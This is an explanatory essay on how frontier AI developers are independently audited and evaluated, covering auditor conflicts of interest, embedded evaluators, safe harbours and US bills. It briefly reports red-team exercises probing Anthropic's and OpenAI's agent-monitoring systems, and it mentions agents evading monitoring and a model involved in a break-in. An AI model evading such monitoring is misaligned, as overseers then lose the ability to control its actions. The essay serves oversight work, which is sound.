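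Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company accountants, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal only partly resolves the central problem, which is that the company usually pays its auditor, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay. Gujarat's central fund and random assignment would be obvious candidates, although random assignment needs more than a few qualified auditors.

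The proposed audits would cover catastrophic risks as well as errors that harm the user, such as false medical information, and social effects, such as addiction to AI. Auditors could therefore check the kinds of claims that chatbot users care about, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic concerned catastrophic risk.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who tests a model from outside can't see whether employees respond to alarms or how the company restricts its own AI agents. Embedded assessments address this by letting outsiders work on the company's premises with access to its systems, staff and documents. Banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on site.

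The early attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or open the relevant infrastructure data directly, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. In October, METR reported that one employee from each group had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had also found new weaknesses.

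Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out seven choices that determine what such an arrangement is worth:

| Choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
| How to gather information | The same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
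| How long to stay | Continuously |
| When to investigate further | After serious incidents or major changes |
| Which terms to settle in advance | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every quarter, marking any redaction that affects the conclusions |
| Where to take serious concerns | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

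Under these recommendations, a developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. The two can be hard to tell apart. An account of how agents evaded a company's monitoring, for example, would help attackers and embarrass the company, so the developer and the evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether to publish it. Someone other than the developer would have to settle the dispute.

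Charnock and colleagues would send serious concerns first to bodies within the companies' own governance, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government if those bodies failed to act. Without that last step, an embedded evaluator could find a serious danger and, short of publishing it, have no way to reach anyone who could force the company to fix it.

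Some outside evaluation is already compulsory. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. But compulsory audits did little good in Gujarat while the plants chose their auditors.

### Evaluators' own conflicts of interest

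METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on fees from developers. But it receives significant free use of developers' models, and it can't do its most valuable work without the developers' permission.

Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The article quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who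 work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, but the objection about authority still applies. Without the veto, Anthropic can't suppress a particular risk analysis, but it can still end the relationship afterwards. An evaluator that expects to come back next year may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

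Epoch AI lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a contract to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics test, for OpenAI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it gains when the industry does well. Epoch AI discloses all this and says it cares deeply about being free to publish what it believes, whoever paid for the research. But people who read its evaluation of a model are unlikely to have read its page about funders.

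Donors can also create conflicts. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% by value of the donations for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Tallinn has given to Epoch AI, and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports both Epoch AI and METR. "Independent funding" can therefore come from people who have also invested in the company under review, though these links don't show that any donor tried to influence an evaluation.

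People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. Few people outside the leading developers have trained or tested frontier models, so such experience is hard to replace. A long waiting period before former employees could audit developers would reduce the conflict of interest, but also the supply of competent auditors. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would probably gain work if developers followed the paper's advice.

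Evaluators have started to write their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and Apollo Research describes its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Anthropic has its own criterion, that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It has also named Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's consultants help businesses adopt Claude, so the firm can have a commercial interest in Anthropic's success even if it owns no shares.

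The evaluators are not fully independent of one another either. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, METR advises the EU's AI Office under contract, and Epoch AI has built a software test for METR. If all four reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would be weaker evidence than four independent opinions, especially if they all relied on information from the same developer.

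### Researchers who have no invitation

Outsiders can avoid some of these conflicts by testing products without the developer's permission, but this carries legal risk. Researchers who try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may be breaking its terms of use, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. This gives the developer some control over independent critics. Researchers without a university or company to pay for a lawyer are the most exposed.

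Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, meaning promises not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith. They would protect only people who follow established good practice, so that someone who stole users' data couldn't claim to be doing research. The rules would have to be precise, because if a developer can decide afterwards whether a researcher acted in good faith, the promise mainly protects researchers whose findings the developer likes.

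### What Congress might change

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October.

| Proposal | What it would change |
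|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator would set up evaluations, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

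The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of who appoints evaluators, because a company couldn't choose or dismiss a government evaluator. It would presumably also settle who pays them. However, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as METR and the developers.

Anthropic's draft would have left the evaluators' qualifications largely to the market. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have displaced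 so much state law, he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had often supported safety even when doing so put it at a disadvantage, for example by backing California's SB 53. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. Its support for SB 53 counts in Anthropic's favour, but in the draft bill it was still proposing rules for its own evaluators.

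### What would help someone who uses a chatbot

Most independent evaluation of AI developers is for experts. METR's reviews may lead a developer to fix its monitoring, and everyone benefits if that prevents an accident. But the reviews don't help someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has misread a blood test. A headline such as "evaluator agrees risk is low" could even mislead that person, because it refers to the risk of a catastrophe.

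Consumer Reports has written standards for advice from AI products, but only in finance. Under these standards, a product that makes a recommendation should give the reasons or data behind it, the circumstances in which it might not apply, and at least one alternative. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether to put all their savings into one fund, it should explain what it based its answer on, mention that the user may need the money sooner than expected, and suggest another option, rather than just say "this is not investment advice".

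Consumer Reports would also have products warn customers about risks they haven't asked about and may not want to hear about, such as a flaw in a plan they have already settled on. Warnings would have to be more detailed for decisions that are more serious or harder to reverse. Companies would have to disclose how they earn money from the conversation and which developer's model they use, which users of Nova AI could not always find out.

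These standards correct several faults of the standing disclaimer, but people can't use them to choose a product until somebody scores the products against them. They also don't require an error rate for each kind of question. A tester could estimate those rates without seeing any confidential material, but would need funding and would have to test again whenever the developers change their models.

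The bills in Congress would do less for ordinary users. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help a company hacked by a model, but apparently not a customer who followed a chatbot's bad advice.
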